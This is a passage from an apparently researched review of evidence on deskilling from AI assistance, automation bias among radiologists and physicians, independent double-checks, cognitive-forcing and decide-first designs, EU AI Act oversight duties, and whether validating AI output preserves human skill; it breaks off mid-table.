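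These experiments show slower learning. A programmer who learned less about Trio in one hour could catch up the next day, and it would be never-skilling only if they never made up the lost practice. That could easily happen at work, where the AI is still there the next day and a supervisor sees only finished tasks. But real trainees might catch up because they have exams, teachers and a career that depends on competence, while the people in the online experiments had little reason to care.

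How long the losses last is also unclear. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might have worn off within hours. But they cite a 2025 experiment by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework still did worse some time later.

Years of AI use could do more harm than one session. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slow, which makes people more likely to ask for the next answer. Many skills also build on earlier ones, so a student who never gets comfortable with fractions will struggle with algebra. And AI tools now require less from their users than the chat assistant in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. Some programmers in that experiment reread the instructions and thought hard before typing a question, which probably helped them learn. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss from tools that write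 and run code with hardly any human input.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) has the longest record, with millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that are easier or harder to hand to a chatbot, and students who work with or without supervision. It concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained from them. The study did not randomise access to AI, so something else may have changed for the same students and problems, but the result makes it less likely that the harm is confined to artificial one-hour experiments.

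Even results from nearly three years of school mathematics are a limited guide to how people become expert at diagnosing machines or reading scans. An expert has seen thousands of cases, including rare ones, and has often learned weeks later which judgements were wrong. A 15-point gap from one hour of programming can't be extrapolated to a whole medical residency. Trainees might make up most of the loss through the cases they handle alone, but they might also handle too few alone to do so.

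## Do required checks make people catch the AI's errors?

Telling people to check an AI's advice doesn't ensure that they catch many of its errors. Trainees who learned their job with an AI running may miss its errors because they never learned the right answers. But in experiments, experienced radiologists and physicians who had studied AI's weaknesses also often followed wrong advice, even when the evidence against it was in front of them. Making people form their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice helps them resist wrong advice, but it seems to make them resist good advice as well.

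These results are about errors caught while the AI is on, not about unaided performance.

### Experts who accept wrong advice

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing what the system didn't flag). In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on both. They found the bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions can't prevent it. They attribute it mainly to people watching an automated system less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. An operator who checks a bearing diagnosis while dealing with three other alarms is therefore especially likely to miss an error in it.

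In an experiment that Sánchez describes, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists use the standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
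|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

As a validation rule would require, these radiologists saw both the case and the suggestion and made the decision themselves. More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled scans right.

The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong advice, because the AI gave the right answer in the first column. Radiologists reading alone might have scored in between. Sánchez also points out that the AI was simulated, that nothing depended on the readings, and that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. It isn't clear how the lower error rate would affect the results, because a reader who often sees an AI fail has more reason to distrust it than one who sees it fail once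 a month.

A rule that requires people to validate the AI's output is harder to apply to errors of omission, because there is no output to validate. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues (2026), in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Still, a rule that makes readers assess every prompt would not have applied to these cancers. Greengrass argues that clinicians should never treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a disease is absent. This is sound advice, but it is hard to follow after a long run of clear scans.

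Training in AI did not protect physicians from ChatGPT's errors in a 2025 trial in Pakistan (Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

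Physicians given the flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the three flawed cases accounted for the whole difference, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. As in the mammography experiment, the comparison group received good advice rather than working alone. Sánchez adds that all the physicians had been trained, so the trial can't show whether the course reduced the problem, only that it didn't eliminate it.

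Evidence from a working clinic is more reassuring. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers did little better than chance at telling the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. They take this as strong evidence that the physicians weren't simply adopting what the chatbot wrote. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly agreed with the physicians, and the comparison doesn't isolate what the physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

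### Double-checks that were rarely independent

A second human checker may also miss the AI's errors, because people follow bad advice from other people too. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and Sánchez reports that it harmed their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. A second checker is useful only if the first checker's answer doesn't influence theirs.

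For decades, hospitals have required a check meant to catch medication errors. Before a nurse gives certain medicines, a second nurse must verify the order, dose, calculation and preparation. At a children's hospital in Sydney, the policy barred the two nurses from telling each other what to expect and set out the steps in a flow chart. In 2016, trained observers watched 298 nurses there give 5,140 doses.

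The policy required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses. A second nurse took part in a complete check for 93.5% of them, but the nurses checked only 36 doses, or 1%, independently. For nearly all the rest, one nurse told the other something about the medicine before or during the check, even with an observer standing beside them.

Double-checks by a second nurse made no clear difference to medication errors. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without one. Errors included any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.21, so a modest benefit remains possible. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, which added up to about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital.

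The same nurses made fewer errors on doses they chose to double-check when no check was required. They double-checked 416 of these 1,577 doses, and made 29 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 37 without one (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). Nurses with less than two years of experience were more likely to ask for an optional check, which suggests that nurses asked when they were unsure. A check that someone wants may get more attention than a required one, though the nurses who asked for checks may also have been more careful in other ways.

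Thirty-six independent checks are too few to tell whether such checks catch more errors. In an earlier simulation with planted errors, seven of 21 pairs of nurses found the errors when told to double-check, compared with two of 22 pairs told to check singly. This is encouraging, but the groups were so small that chance could explain the difference, and two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors.

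The Sydney nurses had to break the policy to influence each other. An operator validating an AI's diagnosis usually sees the AI's answer first, so unless someone designs the process differently, the operator is doing the kind of check the nurses were supposed to avoid.

### Two hundred recommendations a shift

Suppose an AI at the power station makes 200 recommendations a shift, and 2% of them are wrong. An operator who approves everything is right 98% of the time. A careful operator who catches 90% of the errors objects about four times a shift and is right 99.8% of the time. The first operator's log has 200 approvals and the second's has about 196.

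A manager who knew the AI's true error rate could eventually tell a careful operator from one who never objects. Only about one in 38 of the careful operator's shifts would pass without an objection, so a month without any would be suspicious. But the manager usually doesn't know the error rate, and a very accurate AI would also produce a month without objections. Sánchez makes this point about how often doctors override an AI. A rate near zero may mean uncritical acceptance, easy cases or a good model, and a high rate may mean only that people are tired of alerts.

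Objections don't prove that anyone is checking well, either. Here are four operators who face the same 200 recommendations, with *c* again as the share of the AI's errors caught and *f* as the share of its right answers wrongly overruled:

| Operator | Objections | Errors caught, out of 4 | Right answers overruled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |
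| *c* = 90%, *f* = 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 | 99.8% |
| *c* = 50%, *f* = 1% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 98.0% |
| Objects to four at random | 4.0 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 96.1% |

The last three logs look almost identical. The third operator catches half of the errors but is only as accurate as the one who approves everything. The fourth makes the plant less accurate, but a manager who expects about four objections a shift would be satisfied with that log.

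Checking improves accuracy only if the errors it removes outnumber the ones it adds. With *a* again as the AI's accuracy, that means

$$(1-a)\,c > a f$$

The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is for a person to improve on it by overruling it. If the AI is right 98% of the time, an operator who catches 90% of its errors must wrongly overrule fewer than 1.8% of its right answers to raise overall accuracy. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, that limit falls to about 0.09%, or roughly one right answer in 1,100.

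The consequences of errors matter as well as accuracy. If a missed bearing failure could wreck the generator and a false objection takes ten minutes to check with a handheld sensor, the third operator is well worth having, provided that objections lead to another measurement and not straight to a different decision.

The sensitivity index, d′, would distinguish the operators, since it is about 2.3 for the third and zero for the fourth. Calculating it requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, which an approval log doesn't record. The manager would need repair reports, an expert review of a sample, or deliberately planted errors.

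Time also limits how thoroughly people can check. An operator who reviews 200 recommendations in an eight-hour shift without breaks has 2.4 minutes for each. At the Sydney nurses' 6.4 minutes per check, the work would take more than 21 hours. If a rule requires a thorough check of every recommendation, even a conscientious operator will approve most of them without one.

### Making people think before they accept

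Cognitive forcing tries to change how people check instead of telling them to check harder. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement that tasted similar. A simulated AI helped, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the ingredient that was the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one.

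Participants worked under two of these conditions, chosen at random (along with a few exploratory designs):

| Type | Condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI | Participants worked alone |
| Ordinary AI | Explanation | The suggestion appeared at once, with reasons |
| Ordinary AI | Uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's confidence when it was unsure |
| Cognitive forcing | On demand | The suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked for it |
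| Cognitive forcing | Update | Participants decided first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer |
| Cognitive forcing | Wait | The suggestion appeared after 30 seconds |

Forcing clearly helped when the AI was wrong. Participants followed its wrong choice of ingredient 48% of the time with forcing and 64% of the time without it. They picked the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing and 8% with ordinary AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

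The experiment also included people without AI, who picked the right ingredient on the same questions 49% of the time. Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost with ordinary AI, and participants would still have done much better on those questions with no AI. The explanations in the ordinary conditions did not prevent that loss. Sánchez warns more generally that an explanation produced after the fact can raise trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

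Over all the questions, forcing made almost no difference. Participants picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing, 56% with ordinary AI, and 42% without AI. If forcing helped so much on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, it must have hurt on the others. The averages imply that when the AI's suggestion was correct, people were right about 72% of the time with ordinary AI and about 67% with forcing.

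A five-point gap calculated from rounded averages could be noise. If it is real, forcing improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time, and few plants or hospitals would keep an AI with that error rate. Forcing could still be worthwhile with a better AI if following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people liked the system less with forcing, but the evidence is mixed. On a five-point scale, participants rated forcing as more complex than ordinary AI (2.95 against 2.64). Differences in trust (3.72 against 3.91) and in willingness to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) weren't statistically significant, and people found the task about equally difficult. The stronger result is that trusting and liking the AI more correlated with doing worse when it was wrong. That correlation may reflect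 how trusting the participants already were as much as any effect of forcing.

Forcing seemed to help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, it helped people who enjoy demanding mental work do significantly better on the full task of choosing both ingredients, but not those who don't. On the easier task of finding the main carbohydrate, both groups improved by similar amounts (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

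### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Professionals may not behave like online volunteers. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of showing AI advice to 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The AI flagged the findings it predicted were present. Eleven radiologists saw the flags along with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the flags and could revise it.

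The radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI a little less, on 89% of findings compared with 91%. The difference was larger when the AI flagged something, where 65% and 71% of their diagnoses agreed with the flag. On the findings where Fogliato and colleagues considered the correct answer most reliable, the results were:

| | Saw the AI at once | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
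| Right when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Each answer is a yes or no, so the bottom row is also the share of the AI's errors that the radiologists caught. Deciding first seems to have made them catch slightly more errors but also reject slightly more of the AI's right answers. The carbohydrate experiment showed the same pattern, but here the effects are small and the study had too few people to measure them well. Fogliato and colleagues had estimated in advance that they had about a 60% chance of detecting the difference in agreement they expected.

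Radiologists who decided first hardly ever changed their minds. They revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and gave way in about 5% of the cases where they and the AI disagreed. They probably should have given way more often. The AI was right on 94% of findings and these radiologists on 90%, and they disagreed on 11%. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so those figures mean that the AI was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements. (The "right" answer here is the majority view of ten or more other radiologists, who often disagreed among themselves.)

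Having to decide first protected the radiologists somewhat from the AI's errors, but largely by making them ignore the AI. They also rated its advice as less useful. Fogliato and colleagues mention several reasons people find it hard to reverse a decision, including the discomfort of admitting a mistake and a preference for evidence that supports what they already think.

Something similar may have happened to physicians in a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez describes. The physicians scored 76% on difficult written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, although the trial didn't test this. Sánchez's explanation, also untested, is that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, whereas a doctor can check a box around a polyp by looking at it. If he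 is right, required checks should work better for systems that point at evidence than for those that give conclusions.

It might be better to treat any disagreement between a person's first judgement and the AI's answer as a reason to get more information, instead of leaving the person to defend their judgement. In the generator case, the operator and the AI would each give a diagnosis, and someone would take another reading if the two differed. The study gives some reason to think that people won't do this without a rule. Radiologists who disagreed with the AI were less likely to want a colleague's opinion if they had decided before seeing its answer than if they had seen it at once.

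Time was less of an obstacle than Fogliato and colleagues had expected. The typical X-ray took 152 seconds for radiologists who decided first and 139 seconds for the others, and the average times were nearly identical. Individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference.

Earlier experiments on having people decide before seeing the AI's answer, mostly with members of the public, gave mixed results. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Green and Chen found a marginal improvement in people's predictions, while Fogliato's own earlier experiment detected no difference. Deciding first probably does weaken the AI's influence, but these studies don't support the claim that it improves final decisions.

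### Telling people which answers to doubt

Another approach is to keep the workflow the same but show people which recommendations need closer checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had all trained in AI. As in the trial in Pakistan, they diagnosed six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of how likely the recommendation was to be right. Each rating was the average of ratings from three other language models.

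Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The gain is about half the loss from flawed advice in Qazi's trial, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

Directing attention makes sense if attention is the bottleneck, as Parasuraman and Manzey argue. An operator with 2.4 minutes for each of 200 recommendations can't check any of them thoroughly, but could spend 20 minutes on each of the ten that look most doubtful and still have more than half the shift left. The trial doesn't show that the physicians thought harder, though. Some may have followed the traffic light instead of ChatGPT. That works unless the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, in which case the light is green and the physician has even more reason to accept the wrong answer.

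### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and divides responsibility for it between the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or override that output, and stop the system. The system must also enable them to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Article calls automation bias.

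Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisation must also monitor how the system runs and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

These duties specify what overseers must be able to do, but not how well they must do it. Neither Article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or generally requires them to decide before they see the AI's answer. The physicians in Pakistan followed bad advice from ChatGPT even though they were qualified, had studied how to evaluate its output, and were free to ignore it. They would seem to meet much of what the two Articles require of an overseer. Sánchez likewise says that nominal approval can satisfy a requirement for a "human in the loop".

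The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement where they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are some of the main uses of the technology.

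How much a second person adds depends on how separate the two checks are. Suppose each person catches 60% of the false matches. If they work independently, at least one of them will object to 84% of the false matches. If the second person always goes along with the first, the figure stays at 60%. Even if the two never speak, both will have seen the AI's proposed match, and a pair of faces that fools one of them may well fool the other. The true figure should therefore fall between these two, and the results from the Sydney nurses suggest that it could be close to 60%.

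None of these duties applies yet. Sánchez reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed them. For stand-alone high-risk systems, which include remote biometric identification, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, including most medical devices with AI, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

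### The objection that oversight rules give false comfort

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and concludes that people are unable to perform the oversight that most of the policies require. Green argues that these policies can also do harm, because they give governments a reason to adopt algorithms they otherwise couldn't justify. If a system makes bad decisions about benefits or bail, the agency can reply that a person reviews every case. Responsibility also shifts from the officials who bought the system to the employee who approved the decision.

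Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then get a chance to review and approve the plan.

Much of the evidence supports the first part of his argument, but "unable" is too strong. The veterinary radiologists caught around six in ten of the AI's errors on the clearest findings, and very experienced mammography readers still got 45.5% of cases right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Partial checking can be valuable when errors have serious consequences, but it is a poor justification for using a system that would be unacceptable without it.

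Johann Laux (2023) argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that institutions should not assume overseers are reliable, and should build in checks on them, such as limited terms and collective decisions. This answers part of Green's objection, because the failure of a badly designed check isn't an argument against every check. But collective decisions help only if the members think independently, and Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams too.

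Sánchez notes that a doctor could face liability both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a right one. In an opinion article that Sánchez cites, Sokol reports that the body that handles negligence claims against the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI use may have played a part. Sokol advises doctors to record a reason for accepting or rejecting the AI's advice other than the fact that the AI gave it. A written reason makes a disagreement easier to review later.

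An organisation can also reduce how much depends on the overseer. Greengrass cites three properties that Zhang and colleagues propose for managing AI errors: a person can notice the error, can correct it without too much effort, and is protected from serious consequences if nobody notices. Required validation concerns the first two, while the third is a matter of engineering. For example, a plant could prevent an AI diagnosis from shutting down the generator unless a separate vibration sensor has also crossed its limit, even if the operator confirms the diagnosis. That would stop some false alarms from causing a shutdown even when nobody checks them, but it wouldn't help if the AI missed a failing bearing.

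## What do people learn or retain from validating AI output?

No published experiment seems to have compared working experts who had to validate an AI's output with others who used the AI without that step, then tested both groups without the AI months later. The nearest evidence comes from short experiments, mostly with members of the public. Participants learned little from a recommendation they could simply accept, but more when they had to work out the answer from an explanation, or when they answered first and then got reliable feedback. Required validation could therefore preserve some skill, but probably only if operators do part of the diagnosis themselves and later find out the true cause.

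Hümmer and colleagues call for randomised trials of verification training as a protection against skill loss, and Gan and Gan point out that requiring people to click doesn't establish that they are building any skill. Studies of cognitive forcing usually measure outcomes other than skill. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), for example, compares designs by their effects on trust, overreliance and how much people felt the designs helped them think critically. People rated every forcing design above having none, but these ratings don't measure whether they would do the task better a month later.

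### Learning from a meal assistant

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat, and participants met each fact in three different questions. They answered the first and third without AI, and the second with help that varied. Improvement from the first question to the third measured what they had learned from the second. Gajos and Mamykina express this as a share of the person's possible improvement, so going from 50% to 60% counts as 0.20.

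They ran three experiments with 221 to 268 people each. Every experiment tested one kind of AI help against the same two kinds of feedback without AI:

| Help with the second question | Improvement on that question | Improvement on the third, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommendation and explanation, then the person decided | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| The person decided, then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation and could revise | 0.39 | 0.12 |
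| AI explanation without a recommendation, then the person decided | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| No AI: the person decided, then learned only whether they were right | 0.11–0.17 | 0.14–0.19 |
| No AI: the person decided, then learned whether they were right and read the explanation | 0.14–0.18 | 0.32–0.35 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's answers while they had it. But people learned no more from seeing a recommendation with an explanation than from being told "correct" or "not quite", even when they decided on an answer before seeing the recommendation. This is evidence against the idea that deciding first is enough to preserve skill.

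Participants who received feedback without AI also decided first and then read the same explanation, yet they learned about three times as much as people who decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation. One difference that may explain this is that they found out whether they had been right. People with the AI saw only its recommendation, and the instructions had warned them that it wasn't always right, although in fact it was never wrong. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may also have paid less attention to an explanation because it came from an AI, or treated it as optional reading.

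The good result for explanations alone held up when Gajos and Mamykina repeated that experiment with 270 new people, but it is less clear how far it applies to a plant. Someone who has just read that avocados are fatty only has to spot the avocado, whereas an operator who reads that vibration has risen at constant load still has to do most of the diagnosis. The participants had no special expertise in nutrition and took the final test within minutes. People who enjoy demanding mental work also learned more from explanations alone than people who don't (0.39 against 0.26).

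### Explanations that address a likely mistake

People can still learn from an AI that gives recommendations if it explains the right thing. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, had 628 people choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters with different goals and abilities. Participants made five choices alone, then 14 with help from a simulated AI that was right on ten of them, then five more alone.

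The one-sided explanations only gave reasons for the AI's choice. The contrastive ones compared it with the typical wrong answer, a random exercise, or the person's own first answer. The later scores allow for how well people did at the start:

| Help | Correct afterwards, without AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | n/a |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
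| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the typical wrong answer | 47% | 58% |

People learned more from explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with the typical wrong answer than from one-sided explanations (p = 0.02), though the difference of eight percentage points is less than half a question on a five-question test. People who had to decide first scored 43%, not significantly different from either group. So explaining the likely mistake in advance worked at least as well as waiting for people to make it before explaining.

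The gains over having no AI are less certain. Buçinca and colleagues dropped people from the AI groups if they got fewer than 20% of the aided choices right or kept picking the same exercise, but did not apply this rule to the group without AI. That probably made the AI groups look somewhat better. Comparisons among the AI groups don't have this problem.

Deciding first also did not protect people from wrong advice here, unlike in the experiments on cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an explanation of why your own answer is worse than the AI's is persuasive even when the AI is wrong. The design also risks mis-skilling. When the simulated AI made an error, it recommended the wrong exercise that untrained people tend to choose, and explained why it was better than an even worse one. Such an explanation could make an operator who holds a common misconception about bearings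 more confident in it.

How much people learned did not correlate with how competent they felt. A plant therefore can't rely on operators' own reports to find out whether its validation step teaches them anything.

### Choosing the help that teaches most

Perhaps no single kind of help is best for everyone, and the system should choose which kind to give. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on a similar exercise task in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their software could show a recommendation with an explanation, show only an explanation, wait for the person to ask, or give no help. It learned which of these to use in each situation from the records of 142 earlier participants. One version was optimized for accurate decisions during the task, and another for high unaided scores afterwards.

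Accuracy was much easier to improve than learning. In a first experiment with 316 people, the version designed to improve learning beat the version designed to improve accuracy on the later unaided test only among people who don't enjoy demanding mental work. People learned no more from it than from seeing a recommendation and explanation every time. In a second experiment with 964 people, the learning version had no significant advantage over the accuracy version, whether or not people enjoyed demanding mental work. The researchers attribute this partly to a weak signal from only six test questions per person, and partly to the lack of any kind of help that reliably teaches.

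They also found that people accepted more of the AI's errors when they saw only an explanation than when they got other kinds of help. Yet the learning version used explanations alone more than any other kind of help for people who don't enjoy demanding mental work, the group it seemed to help. This may be because people who reason carefully from a misleading explanation can reach the wrong answer themselves. A plant could therefore choose a design because it teaches well and find that operators catch fewer errors with it, or choose one because operators catch more errors and find that they learn less.

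### Tests a week or more later

Almost all of these results come from tests taken straight after practice. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner summarises a study that tested people about eight days later. The researchers randomly assigned 552 American adults to three ways of judging ten health claims. One group saw the AI's verdict before recording a judgement, another saw the evidence and had to record a judgement before the verdict appeared, and a third practised with sources. In the later test, 474 of the participants judged 16 new claims with evidence cards but no AI.

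People who had judged first did no better than people who had seen the verdict first, and possibly did worse (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00, p = 0.052). If people who saw the verdict first got 70% of the new claims right, those who judged first would get about 65% right. Chance could explain the gap, and the two groups also differed in how much feedback they got and whether they could revise. Still, this experiment is the closest of the group to a delayed test of a decide-first rule, and it provides no evidence that the rule helps.

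*Struggle First, Prompt Later* (2025) reports a more favourable result. In its first experiment, people retained statistical knowledge better when they attempted the problem before getting AI help. It recommends fitting such attempts to the mental demands of the task, so the benefit may not carry over to every kind of judgement.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed people who discussed possible misinformation with an AI over four weeks. With the AI's help, their accuracy rose by 21 percentage points. But by the fourth week, their unaided accuracy on new items, measured just after they used the AI, had fallen by 15.3 points, mostly because they got worse at spotting fakes.

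That decline may not be deskilling, because the same people also took unaided tests before using the AI each week, and those scores did not change significantly. A lasting loss of skill should have lowered both sets of scores. People may have become temporarily less vigilant after the AI had done the judging, or the later items may have been harder. As Trattner notes, the study had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout. It does show that four weeks of discussing claims with an AI left people no better at judging them alone.

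*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, reports that in Barcaui's experiment on undergraduate coursework, students who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than the control group on a surprise test 45 days later. The review also covers the programming and fractions experiments, and concludes that later results in such trials repeatedly tracked how much of the thinking people did themselves. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports the same pattern for logic puzzles, where later skill depended more on how much people reasoned independently than on how often they asked the AI for help. Here too, people chose how much to reason, so neither result proves that requiring them to reason would have the same effect.

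### The case for validation as practice

The argument for validation as practice is that operators must think about each diagnosis to assess it, which uses the knowledge that unaided diagnosis requires, and people retain knowledge they keep using. Catching the AI's occasional errors would also give operators practice on difficult cases.

**Validation may not make people think.** Whether it does depends on whether they can complete the step without thinking. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, calls a task "copyable" if a person can get it right by repeating the AI's verdict. In his model, the chance that someone really checks is

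$$q = T + (1-T)\,h$$

where *T* is 1 if the task can't be answered correctly without a check and 0 if it is copyable. The term *h* is the chance that the person checks voluntarily. It falls as the AI seems more reliable and as checking takes more effort, and it rises with the person's confidence in their own judgement. A confirm button has a *T* of 0, so everything depends on *h*.

Warning operators that the AI makes mistakes should raise *h*, but the effect wears off. Trattner assumes that people combine what they have been told with what they see:

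$$\hat\rho = \frac{\kappa\rho_0 + m}{\kappa + n}$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the accuracy the operator was told, $\kappa$ is the number of observed verdicts that would carry the same weight as that statement, *n* is the number of verdicts the operator has seen, and *m* is the number of those that were right. Suppose a plant tells an operator that the AI is right 90% of the time, and the operator gives this the weight of ten observed diagnoses. After 40 correct diagnoses in a row, the operator's estimate of the AI's accuracy is (9 + 40)/50, or 98%.

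Trattner simulated people practising on 24 claims. On average, the simulated people checked 16% of the claims when they believed the AI was always right, 40% when they had heard it made errors but never saw one, and 57% when it did make errors. These numbers follow from his assumptions, and he says they are not evidence about real people. The nurses in Sydney carried out only 1% of their required double-checks independently, which suggests that real checking can be even rarer.

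Self-reported effort isn't conclusive evidence of whether people are thinking, either. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who practised with an AI assistant rated their mental effort almost the same as people who practised without one (a difference of 0.08 on a nine-point scale).

**An operator can confirm an AI's diagnosis without doing the reasoning needed to reach one.** High vibration, for example, fits a failing bearing, but also a misaligned shaft or a loose mounting bolt. If the AI suggests a bearing fault, the operator can truthfully say that the symptoms match without thinking of the other two causes.

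Trattner cites a long-standing finding in memory research that practice helps on a later test to the extent that both require the same mental processing. By that principle, validation should preserve the ability to judge whether a proposed diagnosis fits the readings, but do much less to preserve the ability to come up with a diagnosis. Research on retrieval practice is consistent with this, but nobody seems to have compared the two abilities in the same operators after a period of using AI.

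**People learn little from the effort of deciding unless they find out the right answer.** In the meal experiments, people who decided first learned much more when reliable feedback followed. In a plant, that feedback mostly comes from repair reports, which don't cover every decision. When an operator rejects a warning and the machine keeps running, nobody opens it to check, so the operator may never find out whether the warning was right. A report also has to reach the person who made the decision, who may be on a different shift by then.

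*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of people making decisions with AI, only six of which told participants how their decisions had turned out. Many experiments may therefore underestimate how much people could learn from validating AI output in a workplace with good feedback.

**When an AI is accurate, operators get little practice at catching its errors.** Suppose a plant requires validation only before shutdowns, about four times a month, and the AI is right 95% of the time. The operator then sees about one wrong diagnosis every five months, and an operator who catches half of them catches about one every ten months. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the operator sees only about one wrong diagnosis every two years.

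This objection is less serious than it sounds for general diagnostic skill, because an operator who actually works through a fault gets practice whether or not the AI is right. It is serious for the narrower skill of noticing when this particular AI is wrong, because the operator sees so few examples. A long run of correct answers also gives people a sensible reason to stop checking, and they then lose the diagnostic practice too. Trattner uses the term "accuracy paradox" for the possibility that an AI that is always right may teach people less about judging for themselves than one they know to be fallible.

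### What each form of validation should preserve

If these arguments are right, the forms of validation should differ a lot in what they preserve. The middle column of this table gives predictions for operators who do the step honestly, and the last column gives the nearest experimental result.

| Form of validation | What it should preserve | Nearest finding |
|---|---|---|
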